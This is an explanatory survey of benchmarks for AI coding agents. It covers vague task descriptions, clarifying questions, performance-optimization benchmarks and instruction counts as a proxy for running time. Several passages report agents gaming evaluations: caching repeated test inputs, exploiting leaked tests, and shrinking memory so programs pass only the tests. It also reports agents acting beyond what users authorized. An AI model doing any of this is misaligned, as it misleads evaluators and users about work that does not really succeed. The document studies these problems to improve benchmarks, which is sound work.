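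- **Full:** the agent got the original issue and the developers' discussion of it.
- **Hidden:** the agent got only the summary and could not ask anything.
- **Interaction:** the agent got the summary and had to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. The user knew the full issue, the discussion and which files needed changing, and answered "I don't have that information" to anything else.

The summary for one task described a method failing on a certain kind of input but didn't name the method. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which one, and the user answered `Header.fromstring`.

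The researchers measured three abilities: noticing that information is missing, asking questions that obtain it, and using the answers to solve the task. To test the first, they gave agents either the full issue or the summary and made questions optional, with three levels of encouragement to ask. An agent that always or never asked would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Success with questions, as a share of success with the full issue | Best accuracy at noticing missing information | Questions per task |
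|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 80% | 84% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 80% | 63% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 59% | 69% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 52% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | not stated | 50% | 6.0 |

Asking questions helped every model. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that Claude Haiku 3.5 had the largest relative gain, 74%. It solved 26.8% of the tasks when it asked questions, so it must have solved about 15% without asking.

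The three abilities don't always go together. Haiku used answers about as well as Sonnet 3.5, relative to what each could do with the full issue, but rarely detected that it needed them. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions unless the instructions required it, and then asked 50% more questions than Sonnet 4 to get about the same amount of information. Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. A benchmark that tells agents to ask questions therefore hides any failure to ask unprompted, which users would notice because most people don't tell an agent to question them.

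The summaries leave out more than most real requests do. The researchers told GPT-4o to make them too vague to solve, and it removed code snippets and error messages that people often include even in poor reports. Most of the details in the hidden condition were therefore unfairly withheld, and a model could do well by remembering the original fix. The simulated user was probably also more helpful than a real one. The models tested are now old. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4% of an underspecified version of the same benchmark. The paper's harness separates spotting missing information from writing code, and it did significantly better than a single agent.

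Other benchmarks let the user respond while the agent works. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user begins with an incomplete request, looks at the agent's plan and files, and reveals further requirements as feedback. *SWE-Together* (2026) recreates 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions and also counts how often the user has to correct the agent. Stronger agents generally solved more tasks and needed fewer corrections. Counting corrections is useful because two agents can reach the same result while one takes far more of the user's time.

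Guessing can also do harm that a failed test doesn't capture. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on 69 groups of tasks that involve running live computer systems, where an agent that misreads a vague instruction may change the wrong system. Its scoring therefore separates safe success from acting on the wrong target or doing more than the user authorized. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction didn't make the target clear.

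### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Ambig-SWE removed details from finished descriptions, whereas Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, kept the original requests and looked for requirements that were already missing. They interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they usually need to clarify before writing code, and sorted the answers into six categories, including the purpose of a change, the meaning of the data and the project's naming conventions. AI agents then searched 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects for such requirements, and two of the researchers reviewed the results. The team found an average of 4.5 unwritten requirements per task.

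One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. A user reported that it removed spaces at the ends of values when importing TSV files (tables with columns separated by tabs), even with trimming switched off. The fix also had to leave the import of CSV files, which use commas, unchanged, but the task didn't say so. Leaving this detail out is fair because the user complained only about TSV, and an agent that reads the code can see that the two formats share an importer.

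Zhou and colleagues ran six models in each of three harnesses, and the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A language model then compared each failed attempt with the list of requirements and the reference plan, and assigned the failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Agents failed by missing a requirement in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the model and harness. This was the most common cause of failure for most pairings. In a check of 50 failures, the language model's classification matched the human reviewers' in 46.

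The result probably overstates how often agents miss something they could have known. The researchers drew the requirements partly from the developer's finished patch and the discussion around it, which the agents never saw. Their review confirmed that the development record supported each requirement, but this doesn't guarantee that someone could have found the requirement beforehand. The agents also had nobody to ask. Classifying each failure by its earliest mistake biases the count towards requirements errors over coding errors, because understanding the request comes first.

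Kim and colleagues measured which missing details matter. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, sorted the sentences of each description by the kind of information they contained, and rewrote them in the casual style of real users. They could then remove one kind of information at a time while keeping the task and tests the same. Changing only the style had no consistent effect, and neither did removing the steps to reproduce a bug or the details of the user's system. But removing the desired behaviour from bug reports lowered the share of tasks solved by 7 to 9 percentage points for all four models in this experiment.

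An agent can often work out the steps that reproduce a fault by running the program, but it can't always work out what behavior the user wants instead, and the tests still check for the original answer. Some of the drop therefore fairly reflects agents' failure to infer details they could have found, and some comes from details they had no way to find. Kim and colleagues don't separate the two.

### Sharper differences or more luck

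Vague descriptions can widen or narrow the gap between models. Suppose agent A completes 80 of 100 fully specified tasks and agent B completes 60. The designer then removes one detail from each description, and the tests accept only one of two equally plausible choices. If nothing reveals the right one, both agents guess correctly half the time. Their expected scores fall to 40 and 30, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. The scores are about as noisy as before, so luck is more likely to decide which agent comes first.

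If the repository does reveal the detail, the gap can grow. Suppose A finds it in 90% of tasks and B in 50%, regardless of how hard the coding is. A then scores 72 and B scores 30, so the gap more than doubles, from 20 points to 42.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and may question a simulated client, who knows all the requirements, before it writes any code. The researchers also ran two models with the complete requirements and no client.

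| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Incomplete request, questions allowed | 49% | 39% | 10 points |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% | 4 points |

When the agents couldn't ask questions, the tasks were almost impossible for both models, so the scores didn't show which was better. The gap was widest when the agents could ask about the missing details. This fits the invented example, but each score in the middle row is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so the pattern may not hold up. With questions allowed, nine models scored between 39% and 67%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Only two of the nine were also tested with the complete requirements, so nobody knows whether the other seven would have scored closer together under that condition.

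Kim and colleagues tested more models but did not let them ask questions. When they gave seven models task descriptions as sparse as real requests, success rates fell by 6.4 points on average. All seven lost a similar share of their original score, between 10% and 16%, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 19.8 points to 15.8.

The spread among four models near the top grew from 1.7 points to 3.3, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that models that looked interchangeable actually differ. But they chose these four because their original scores were close together, and chance alone will usually spread such a group out again. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it led Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point, and scores typically varied by about a point between runs. Kim and colleagues call the shift between these two models significant and put it at 3.7 points,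 but their published averages give only 1.5.

*20k bug that changed evals* (Zencoder, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Zencoder, which sells software for running coding agents, tested 15 model configurations on SWE-Bench Pro with the usual detailed descriptions and again with minimal ones that a software bug had produced. It reports that the spread grew from 11.6 points to 46.3 across all 15 configurations, and from about 6 points to about 26 among frontier models, though it doesn't list which models it counted as frontier. Zencoder concludes that vague tasks reveal real differences that detailed instructions hide.

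However, the same bug also showed the agents the tests they had to pass. Twelve of the 15 scores went up, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50.7% to 78.9%, which a shorter description can hardly explain. Some OpenAI models refused to continue when something about a task seemed wrong, and one of them exposed the bug by objecting to the leaked tests. The wider spread therefore reflects whether and how well each model used the tests, as well as how it handled vague instructions. To measure the effect of vagueness alone, Zencoder would have to shorten the descriptions without showing the tests, and keep only tasks in which the agent could still find out what the tests require.

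## What "make it faster" leaves undecided

People who ask for a faster program often don't say which operation they are waiting for, which machine they are using, or what they would give up for a shorter wait, whereas people who report a fault usually describe what goes wrong. An agent can work out some of this from the repository, but much of it depends on how people use the program. The request leaves at least eight choices open, and each can affect which of two correct patches is better.

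### Eight open choices

The same patch can help one workload and hurt another. A patch that makes the photograph program read its files in larger blocks might halve the running time on 50-megabyte photographs but increase it by 10% on thumbnails. A wedding photographer would want this patch, but an online shop that handles only thumbnails would not.

"Faster" can mean lower latency, the time one request takes, or higher throughput, the number of requests the system completes in an hour. If the program runs as a web service, one version might process photographs one at a time at 0.2 seconds each, which is 18,000 an hour. Another might collect 50 photographs and process them together in 5 seconds. This doubles the throughput to 36,000 an hour, but every user waits at least 5 seconds.

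The designer also has to decide whether startup, compilation, loading and caching count. A version that builds a colour table at startup might need 3 extra seconds and then save 10 milliseconds per photograph. It saves time overall only after 300 photographs, but if the timer starts once the table is ready, it looks faster on every folder. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a real case in a program that simulates quantum circuits. One change postponed the loading of some large libraries, and another made those libraries unnecessary for the circuits in the test. With the second change in place, the first made the program more than six times as fast on a timer that included startup. Most of that gain would have disappeared if the timer had started after loading.

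Caching, or storing answers for reuse, helps only when users repeat a request. Some early tests for GSO called functions repeatedly with the same inputs, so models stored the first answer. Shetty and colleagues then changed how the tests repeat runs.

The best patch may also depend on the hardware, including the number of cores. A company with identical new servers might want code that uses the latest processor instructions, while one that sells the program to the public might prefer a smaller speedup that also works on a ten-year-old laptop.

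People also disagree about which edits are acceptable. A company that runs the program on its own servers would welcome a faster build setting, but a library's developer gains little from one if users compile the code themselves. Liu and colleagues tested how much standard settings could speed up programs without any change to the source code. Only the molecular simulator GROMACS became more than 1.25 times as fast, reaching 2.23 times its original speed. GPT-6 Astra, which could also edit the source code, made GROMACS 2.18 to 2.21 times as fast in three attempts, so the settings alone did as well as the agent on this task.

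"Make it faster" also leaves open which outputs must stay identical. Computers round numbers, so adding the same values in a different order can change the last digits. This is harmless in a holiday photograph, but a laboratory that compares images bit by bit would have to reject the faster version. When an agent compiled SIESTA, a program for simulating materials, for one specific processor, 662 of 868 output values differed from the reference until the agent stopped certain arithmetic operations from being combined.

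A program can run faster by using more memory. Keeping every decoded photograph in memory might cut the time from 10 seconds to 6 but raise memory use from 200 megabytes to 6 gigabytes. This is worthwhile on a large workstation but impossible on a server with 4 gigabytes of memory.

Finally, someone has to decide how much speedup is enough. A one-line patch might cut running time by 10%, while another cuts it by 40% but adds 600 lines that the team must maintain. The small patch is probably enough for a program that runs once a night, but the large one could pay for itself within days if the program occupies a thousand servers.

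### How five benchmarks settle the choices

To build GSO, Shetty and colleagues had a language model write performance tests based on past changes to real projects, and kept the changes that made these tests run faster. The agent sees one test but has to do well on all of them, and is told not to optimize only for the inputs it sees. They call the visible test a "precise specification", but a test can leave some choices open. In their example, the agent must speed up text replacement in NumPy, a mathematics library. The test script prepares lines from a book and 1,000 random strings before the timer starts. It then compares only the shape of the result and its first five entries with the expected answer, so a patch that got the sixth entry wrong would pass.

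*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) times the unit tests a project already has, which are short checks of individual functions. The agent gets the names of the functions to speed up but not the tests, because it might otherwise strip the code down to what the tests use. The original code runs these tests in only 0.28 seconds on average, so they may not reveal improvements that matter only for large amounts of data.

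*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent one hand-written workload script per task. The project's own tests check correctness, and the agent has to find the relevant ones itself. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is built from 957 bottlenecks in 70 scientific Python projects and uses workloads that the projects' developers maintain to track speed. Accelerate Bench has 32 tasks based on programs and themes from supercomputing competitions and times a complete run of each program.

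| Benchmark | Workload | Check of the outputs | Hardware | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | Several generated tests per task, one of them visible | Comparisons inside the same tests | 64 virtual cores, 256 GB | At least 95% of the reference patch's speed |
| SWE-Perf | Existing unit tests for named functions | The same unit tests | 5 cores, 16 GB | A statistically reliable gain over the baseline |
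| SWE-fficiency | One visible script per task | The project's own tests | 4 virtual cores, 16 GB | The reference patch's speedup |
| FormulaCode | 265 workloads per task on average | Unit tests and stored results | One fixed cloud configuration | The reference patch's speedup on the same workloads |
| Accelerate Bench | A complete program run on private inputs | Full outputs, within stated tolerances | 4 or 8 cores, 4 to 32 GB | As much of the baseline's time saved as possible |

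The same patch could succeed on one of these benchmarks and fail on another. If it made a function ten times as fast on large tables but slightly slower on small ones, a script with a large table would show a huge gain, while short unit tests might show a loss. A reference patch gives the designer a realistic target if its speedup can be reproduced on other machines. Without one, as in Accelerate Bench, a score also depends on how much the original program could be improved.

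All five benchmarks mainly time fixed jobs, so the design of each job determines whether latency or throughput matters more. Memory rarely affects the score. GSO doesn't measure it, and in Accelerate Bench it matters only if a program reaches the limit and fails. However, FormulaCode's workloads can measure memory as well as time.

### An exact request that leaves the method open

An Accelerate Bench task comes with a working program, scripts to build and run it, and written rules on what the agent may edit, what the timer covers and what the program must produce. Within those rules, the agent can change the algorithm, the source code, the compiler settings or the libraries. It has eight hours and unlimited use of a public test, which rebuilds the program, runs it on about two inputs, and reports whether the outputs are correct and how long the run took. The agent can't see the code that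 checks the outputs. Afterwards, a hidden test rebuilds the program and typically runs it on four private inputs, which are often larger or newly generated.

Three of the contracts look like this:

| Task | Permitted edits | Timed work | Required results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROMACS | All source code and supported build settings | The complete simulation | Particle paths, energies and final state, with the same results when repeated |
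| HPCG-derived | Source code, solution method, entry point and build settings | Reading the input, building the matrix, setup, two solutions and writing the output | Two full solutions with an absolute error of at most 10⁻⁸ and a relative residual of at most 10⁻⁹ |
| Paged generation | The application's modules and helper code | Loading a language model, reading the prompt, generating text, saving the state and resuming in a new process | Correct model states, probabilities and text, and an exact recovery from the saved state |

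In the GROMACS task, the timer excludes compilation and input preparation, so an agent can choose a slow build that produces a fast program. The HPCG-derived task asks for the solution of a large system of equations for two sets of values, and its timer includes setup. Long preparation therefore helps only if it saves more time than it adds. In paged generation, an agent gains nothing by generating text faster if saving and resuming become slower by the same amount. Liu and colleagues tried lossless compression of the saved state, which the contract allowed, but the whole program ran at only 0.89 times its original speed.

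The HPCG-derived task leaves agents much freedom in how they make the program faster. The original program approaches the solution in repeated steps, but the matrix has a regular structure that also permits a direct calculation, and the contract allows a new method. GPT-6 Astra's three programs were 29 to 37 times as fast as the original. That speedup would be very useful to someone who always solves this kind of system, but someone who needs a solver for arbitrary matrices might gain nothing from a direct method. Under the contract, a solver that works only for this kind of system is acceptable, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the task follows the official HPCG rules.

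To check whether the hidden tests enforce the contracts, the researchers wrote eight invalid shortcuts for the HPCG-derived and paged-generation tasks, such as leaving out the second solution. The tests rejected all eight and accepted every valid version. Four of the shortcuts, including one that skipped a generation step, had passed older tests that checked only one component of the text generator. However, these checks cover only two of the 32 tasks.

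Writing an exact task description evidently takes several attempts. For version 1.1, Liu and colleagues compared every description with its hidden tests and rewrote all 32 to state the timing boundaries, tolerances and grounds for rejection. But when they judged 173 finished programs twice more, ten passed once and failed once. Seven of the ten had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and many tasks generate new inputs each time a program is judged.

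### One patch on many workloads

A patch that helps some users of a library can slow down others. Suppose a library has 100 workloads, and a patch halves the time of ten and doubles the time of five. FormulaCode combines workloads with a geometric mean, multiplying the 100 speedups and taking the hundredth root. The result is about 1.035, so the library looks 3.5% faster overall, although some users now wait twice as long.

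Sehgal and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses on 108 of the 957 tasks. They compared each agent's overall speedup with its worst slowdown per task. The human reference patches had the highest overall speedup, 1.104, compared with 1.099 for the best agent, but they also caused large slowdowns on some workloads. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the human developers were better at balancing competing workloads.

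The developers gained more on average, but whether they made the right trade-off depends on how often people run the workloads that became slower. The geometric mean doesn't account for this because it weights every workload equally. A developer may know that hardly anyone uses a certain function, but an agent that sees only a list of workloads has no reason to treat that function differently.

A program can also become faster on some of a task's inputs and slower on others. In an earlier set of Accelerate Bench runs, 342 correct programs with complete timings were faster overall than the baseline, but 102 of them were slower on at least one input. Only 28 had a slowdown of more than 5%. All 107 programs that were at least twice as fast overall were faster on every input. When the overall gain is small, it is therefore worth checking the timing for each input, especially if some users depend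 on only one of them.

### Time against memory

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) measures memory as well as running time. It contains 102 optimizations from three Python data libraries and runs each on several combinations of input size, data type and settings. It records both peak memory and time-weighted memory, which is the average amount in use over the whole run. If a program needs 1 gigabyte for nine seconds and 5 gigabytes for one second, its peak is 5 gigabytes and its time-weighted use is 1.4 gigabytes. The peak determines whether the program fits on a machine, while the average gives a better idea of how much memory it leaves for other programs.

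The reference patches improved running time on 93.1% of the tasks and peak memory on 70.6%, so they improved both on at least 63.7%. Time and memory often improve together because making fewer temporary copies of data reduces both. In one task from xarray, a library for labelled data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed a repeated selection step. On the largest inputs, the code became about 100 times as fast, and its peak memory fell to about a sixteenth of what it had been.

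These patches may make the conflict look rarer than it is, because the projects' maintainers had accepted all of them. A patch that doubled the speed but used ten times the memory might never have entered the sample. Sarıkayak and colleagues don't report how many patches improved one but worsened the other.

Agents rarely saved memory. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, using the same harness and at most 50 steps, measurably changed running time on 15% to 18% of the tasks. Claude measurably changed peak memory on 2% of them, and the other two models did so on none. Their instructions listed all three measures as goals and ruled out improving one through "a substantial regression in another".

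How large a regression is "substantial" remains undecided. Sarıkayak and colleagues report the three measures separately, which lets readers decide how much extra memory a speedup is worth but doesn't produce a single ranking. A designer who wants one ranking could instead set a limit, such as no more than 20% extra memory, and then compare only the times.

### Who finds out what should be faster

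Engineers might object that exact contracts remove the hardest part of their work, which is finding out what should be faster. This involves choosing a goal, by learning which operation users wait for and how the delay affects them, and diagnosis, which means finding the code that makes the operation slow. All five benchmarks supply the goal, so none tests whether an agent can choose one, but they differ in how they handle diagnosis.

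SWE-Perf does some of the diagnosis for the agent by naming functions. This was for practical reasons. The xarray project alone has more than 220,000 tests on average, which can take over an hour to run on one core, and a large project has many places to improve. The paper encourages future benchmarks to stop naming functions as models become more capable.

Ma and colleagues argue that SWE-Perf and GSO test diagnosis too little, although they overlook that GSO's agents see one of the performance tests. Their own results suggest that diagnosis remains hard even with an exact workload, since more than 68% of the reference patches' gains came from functions that the models never edited. In a similar example from Accelerate Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash optimized one file of a program for solving equations, then found that the program never used that code and had to move its work elsewhere.

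Diagnosis is only part of the difficulty. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, written plans that were based on the reference patches and named the files to change. It still succeeded in only 5.7% of individual attempts.

The objection is stronger for the choice of goal. Ma and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the reference patch and the relevant files, then had it write workloads. In 47% of cases, the patch made no significant difference to the workload's running time. Newer models may do better, but turning a vague complaint about speed into a useful measurement is a skill, and a benchmark that supplies the workload can't test it.

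A separate benchmark could test that skill without making the scoring vague. Liu and colleagues mention ECO, a system for large data centres that chooses which code to improve by measuring where a fleet of computers spends its time. A benchmark designer could give an agent similar measurements, let it choose what to optimize, and then time the optimized code on later usage that the agent hasn't seen.

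## Counting instructions instead of measuring time

Some benchmark designers use a program's instruction count, the number of machine instructions it executes in a run, as a proxy for its running time. The count is almost the same in every run, while running time varies. However, a program can execute fewer instructions and still take longer.

### Three meanings of "fewer instructions"

A programmer who says that new code has "fewer instructions" could mean that the source code is shorter, that the compiled file contains fewer machine instructions, or that the processor executes fewer of them during a run. The number of executed instructions can rise even when the source code and compiled file get shorter.

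Suppose the photograph program adds up the brightness of 1,000 pixels. A simple loop needs four machine instructions: add a pixel to the total, move to the next pixel, check whether any are left, and jump back to the start. The loop runs 1,000 times, so the processor executes 4,000 instructions. A longer version adds four pixels on each pass. Its loop has seven instructions, four additions and one each of the other three, and runs 250 times, for a total of 1,750. If someone tidies the longer version into the simple one, the source code and the compiled file both shrink, but the processor executes more than twice as many instructions.

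SQLite's developers measured this trade-off in 2017 by compiling the database program with a setting that favours small files and with one that favours speed. The speed setting made the file 66% larger but the program 2% to 3% faster, judging by the number of instructions it executed. SQLite's documentation calls these figures "CPU cycles", but the developers' slides, *Performance Improvements* (2015), label the same kind of measurement as instructions.

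### From instructions to seconds

For a program that keeps one core busy, the running time follows from a simple formula:

time = instructions executed × average cycles per instruction ÷ clock frequency

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock, and a 3 GHz processor has 3 billion of them per second. The average number of cycles per instruction can be less than one because modern processors work on several instructions at once. Here are two invented programs that do the same job on the same 3 GHz processor:

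| Program | Instructions executed | Cycles per instruction | Total cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 0.4 | 4 billion | 1.33 s |
| B | 6 billion | 1.5 | 9 billion | 3 s |

Program B executes 40% fewer instructions but takes 2.25 times as long. A benchmark based on instruction counts would rank it first.

Four things commonly raise the number of cycles per instruction:

- **Cache misses:** Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the data isn't there, the processor may wait hundreds of cycles for it to arrive from main memory. Reading a large photograph column by column takes about as many instructions as reading it row by row, but it can take several times as long, because the pixels of a row are next to each other in memory and those of a column are not.
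- **Mispredicted branches:** When a program reaches an "if", the processor guesses the outcome and carries on. After a wrong guess, it has to throw that work away.
- **Slow operations:** A division takes longer than an addition, but each counts as one instruction. Processors also break instructions into smaller steps, as Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #99*, explains, and some instructions need more steps than others.
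- **Dependency chains:** If every calculation needs the result of the one before, the processor can't work on several at once.

Because of these effects, the count can overstate or understate an improvement. It probably overstates the gain from SQLite's faster setting. A file that is 66% larger doesn't fit into the cache as easily, so the processor more often has to wait for the program's own instructions. SQLite's developers didn't include these delays in their measurements, and they warn that the larger version might not be faster in practice.

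Instruction counts can understate an improvement in speed. In the online discussion *What is perf.rust-lang.org measuring and why is "instructions:u" the default?*, Nicholas Nethercote, who works on the Rust compiler's speed, pointed to a large improvement that reduced running time somewhat more than the instruction count.

A program's instruction count can rise while its wall-clock time falls. In *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?*, Tratt (2022) split a file-search program into two threads, which raised its instruction count by about 5% but cut its wall-clock time by about 7%.

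### COFFE and EvalPerf

The best-known benchmarks that count instructions test language models on short programs, whereas the speed benchmarks for coding agents described earlier mostly measure time. *COFFE* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 398 function-level problems, where the model writes a single Python function, and 358 file-level problems, where it writes a complete program that reads its own input. The original tests used small inputs, on which fast and slow solutions are hard to tell apart, so the researchers added about five demanding tests per problem.

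COFFE's success metric, efficient@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct and executes fewer instructions than the best reference solution. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and f of them meet both conditions, then

efficient@k = 1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts, six are correct, and three of those beat the reference. Its efficient@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 30%, and its efficient@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 53%.

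Ranking by efficient@1 instead of correctness changed the order of some models. On the file-level problems, GPT-4o gave more correct answers than Llama 3.1 405B (91% to 89%), but Llama had the higher efficient@1 (47% to 43%). Whether users would see the same order depends on how well the instruction count tracks running time.

To check this, Peng and colleagues ran each reference solution 12 times, dropped the highest and lowest results, and compared the two measures. The last two columns of this table show the typical spread between repeated runs as a share of the average.

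| Source of the problems | Correlation between count and time | Spread of running times | Spread of instruction counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.00 | 5.65% | 0.005% |
| MBPP | 1.00 | 5.31% | 0.004% |
| Code Contests | 0.99 | 2.37% | 0.003% |
| APPS | 0.96 | 2.47% | 0.003% |

The count is much steadier, because other programs can slow a program down without adding instructions to it. Peng and colleagues also conclude from the correlations that the count can replace time. They argue that the instruction count is the only part of the formula that depends on the program, while the cycles per instruction and the clock speed depend on the machine. But the cycles per instruction depend on the program too. On the same processor, program B needs almost four times as many cycles per instruction as program A.

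Instruction counts can correlate highly with running time and still put two programs in the wrong order. Suppose four programs execute 9, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion instructions and take 6, 5, 50 and 500 seconds. The correlation is above 0.999, but the first program takes longer than the second despite executing fewer instructions. Small errors like this can matter in COFFE because it compares solutions to the same problem, and a solution beats the reference even if it saves very few instructions.

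The researchers also calculated the correlations on the original small tests, because they had used instruction counts to choose the demanding ones and testing the count on those would have been unfair. But larger inputs are more likely to overflow the cache, and instruction count and running time tend to diverge when that happens. On the other hand, all the solutions are in Python and run through the same interpreter, so their cycles per instruction probably vary less than those of compiled programs.

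EvalPerf, an earlier benchmark, is less sensitive to small differences. Liu, Xie and colleagues selected 121 Python tasks and collected many correct solutions to each from language models (*Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, 2024). They sorted these solutions by instruction count and started a new group wherever the count dropped by more than about 20%. A new solution's score is roughly the share of the collected solutions that it matches or beats. Two neighbouring groups would be in the wrong order only if the one with fewer instructions needed at least 25% more cycles per instruction.

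EvalPerf reads instruction counts from hardware counters, which are built into the processor and hardly slow the program down. On four computers, GPT-4's score stayed between 89.9 and 90.7. This shows that other researchers can reproduce the score, but not that ranking the models by running time would give the same order.

Researchers now also use the count to train models. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) describes a training method that compares the instruction counts of a group of solutions, so that random delays don't affect the result. This comparison would favour program B over program A, so a model could learn to write code that executes fewer instructions but takes longer. The researchers could check whether this happens by also timing the trained model's programs.

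### Why compiler and database developers count instructions

Software developers have counted instructions for years to find improvements too small to detect by timing. SQLite's developers run about 30,000 typical database commands under Cachegrind, a tool that executes a program in simulation and counts its instructions. The counts agree to at least seven digits between runs, while running times hardly agree beyond the first digit. The developers can therefore detect and keep changes that save only 0.05%. Together with larger improvements, such changes reduced the standard workload from 1,408 million instructions in version 3.8.0 to 692 million in version 3.8.11.

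Compiler developers give similar reasons. Red Hat's *how single iteration instcombine improves llvm compile time* (2023) explains that the speed of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, usually changes in many small steps of about 0.1%. In a discussion among Cranelift compiler developers (Seward, Bouvier and Schneidereit, 2020), Seward said the team couldn't have tuned one component using running times alone, because each change affected the instruction count by only about 1%.

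Nethercote, who wrote Cachegrind, defends the method most fully. He considers time the "ultimate metric", but says it varies too much to show reliably whether a change of less than 1% helped. With instruction counts, he can detect changes of 0.3%. In his experience, the count and the time rarely diverge much.

Other developers in the Rust discussion were less convinced. One said that their most important improvements came from better algorithms and from the system around the program, such as fewer delays in fetching data from disk, and that cycle counts capture these improvements better than instruction counts do. The Rust project's default count also leaves out instructions that the operating system executes for the compiler. A change to how the compiler reads files could therefore make it faster or slower without changing the count much.

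The count also depends on the compiler and the operating system. SQLite's published graph ends in early 2025, when the developers switched off the machine that had produced all its measurements. A newer compiler would have given different counts for the same source code, so the developers would have had to repeat all 61 measurements to extend the graph.

The count can vary slightly even on one system. Mennicken, Buzzard and van Doorn (2025) discussed a 0.6% rise in the instruction count of a large mathematics library written in Lean. The change behind it looked harmless, and the count soon fell again. Van Doorn judged the rise to be noise, although it was twice the size of the changes Nethercote can detect in Rust.

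### Simulated cycles

A simulator can estimate how many cycles a program would take as well as count the instructions it executes. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) used a simulator to estimate running times for PIE, a collection of more than 77,000 pairs of C++ programs in which a programmer had made an earlier competition entry faster. When they timed 500 pairs of identical programs on real hardware, the second program appeared to be 1.12 times as fast on average.

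To avoid such false improvements, they used gem5, a program that simulates a whole computer, configured to model an Intel Skylake processor. The simulated time is the same on every run and includes delays, such as cache misses, that an instruction count ignores. In the invented example above, a good simulator would rank program A ahead of program B. It would also let researchers estimate how a program performs on a processor they don't have.

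However, the result is only as accurate as the model of the processor. A simulated Skylake can't show whether a program is faster on a newer chip with a larger cache, and the model may also differ from a real Skylake. Simpler tools are less accurate. Callgrind, an extended version of Cachegrind, can estimate cycles, but Nethercote doesn't trust the estimates because Callgrind's cache model is basic. Another developer in the same discussion warned that the underlying software runs threads one at a time, so it represents parallel programs badly.

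Simulation is also slow. Dominique, a member of SQLite's mailing list, ran a command that took 0.27 seconds on its own and 13.8 seconds under Cachegrind. With the processor's own counters, it took 0.28 seconds. gem5 imitates the processor in much more detail than Cachegrind, and PIE required more than 42.8 million simulations. Shypula and colleagues removed the tests that would have taken more than two minutes in the simulator, and they note that a different limit could change the results. Such a limit removes the longest tests, although users often most want to shorten long runs.

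A benchmark designer could instead count real cycles with the processor's counters. These counts include the cycles spent waiting on cache misses and need no simulator, but they vary almost as much as time does, because other programs compete for the same cache. Nethercote therefore sees little advantage in them. A developer who prefers cycles suggested reducing the variation by fixing the clock speed, restarting the computer between measurements, running the program once before measuring, and repeating each measurement.

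A better metric can't make up for poor tests. Shypula and colleagues examined 120 programs that their best model had optimized, and in ten of them the speedup came from reserving less memory for data. The smaller amount was enough for the tests but might be too small for other valid inputs. A simulator measures that speedup precisely even if the program would fail for some users.

### When the count reverses a comparison

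On the same processor at the same clock speed, the ratio of two programs' running times is the ratio of their instruction counts multiplied by the ratio of their cycles per instruction. Program B executes 0.6 times as many instructions as program A but uses 3.75 times as many cycles per instruction, so it takes 0.6 × 3.75 = 2.25 times as long. Instruction counts rank two programs in the wrong order when the program with fewer instructions uses enough extra cycles per instruction to take longer overall.

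The count is therefore most reliable for comparing two versions of a program that use the same algorithm, run on one thread and differ only by a small change. Such a change usually doesn't alter how the program accesses memory, so the cycles per instruction stay about the same. But even a small change could slow the program down while reducing the instruction count, for example if the count falls by 0.1% and the cycles per instruction rise by 0.2%. Tratt sometimes relies on the count for small changes to large programs, but says it is hard to know which changes are small enough.

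Counts are also useful for catching regressions, which are changes that accidentally make a program slower. If the count jumps after a change, a developer can investigate and time both versions, so a false alarm creates only a little extra work. In a benchmark, a wrong result may enter a ranking without this check.

Python Speed's *Testing the compiler optimizations your code relies on* describes how to use instruction counts to check directly whether a compiler has turned a loop into code that does the same amount of work for any input. If it has, the count stays nearly constant as the input grows.

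Comparisons between models rarely meet these conditions. When two models optimize the same program, one might store results in a large table while the other recalculates them each time. The table may save many instructions but cause many cache misses. If one model often uses such tables, instruction counts will overstate its speedups across the benchmark, and running more tasks won't remove the error.

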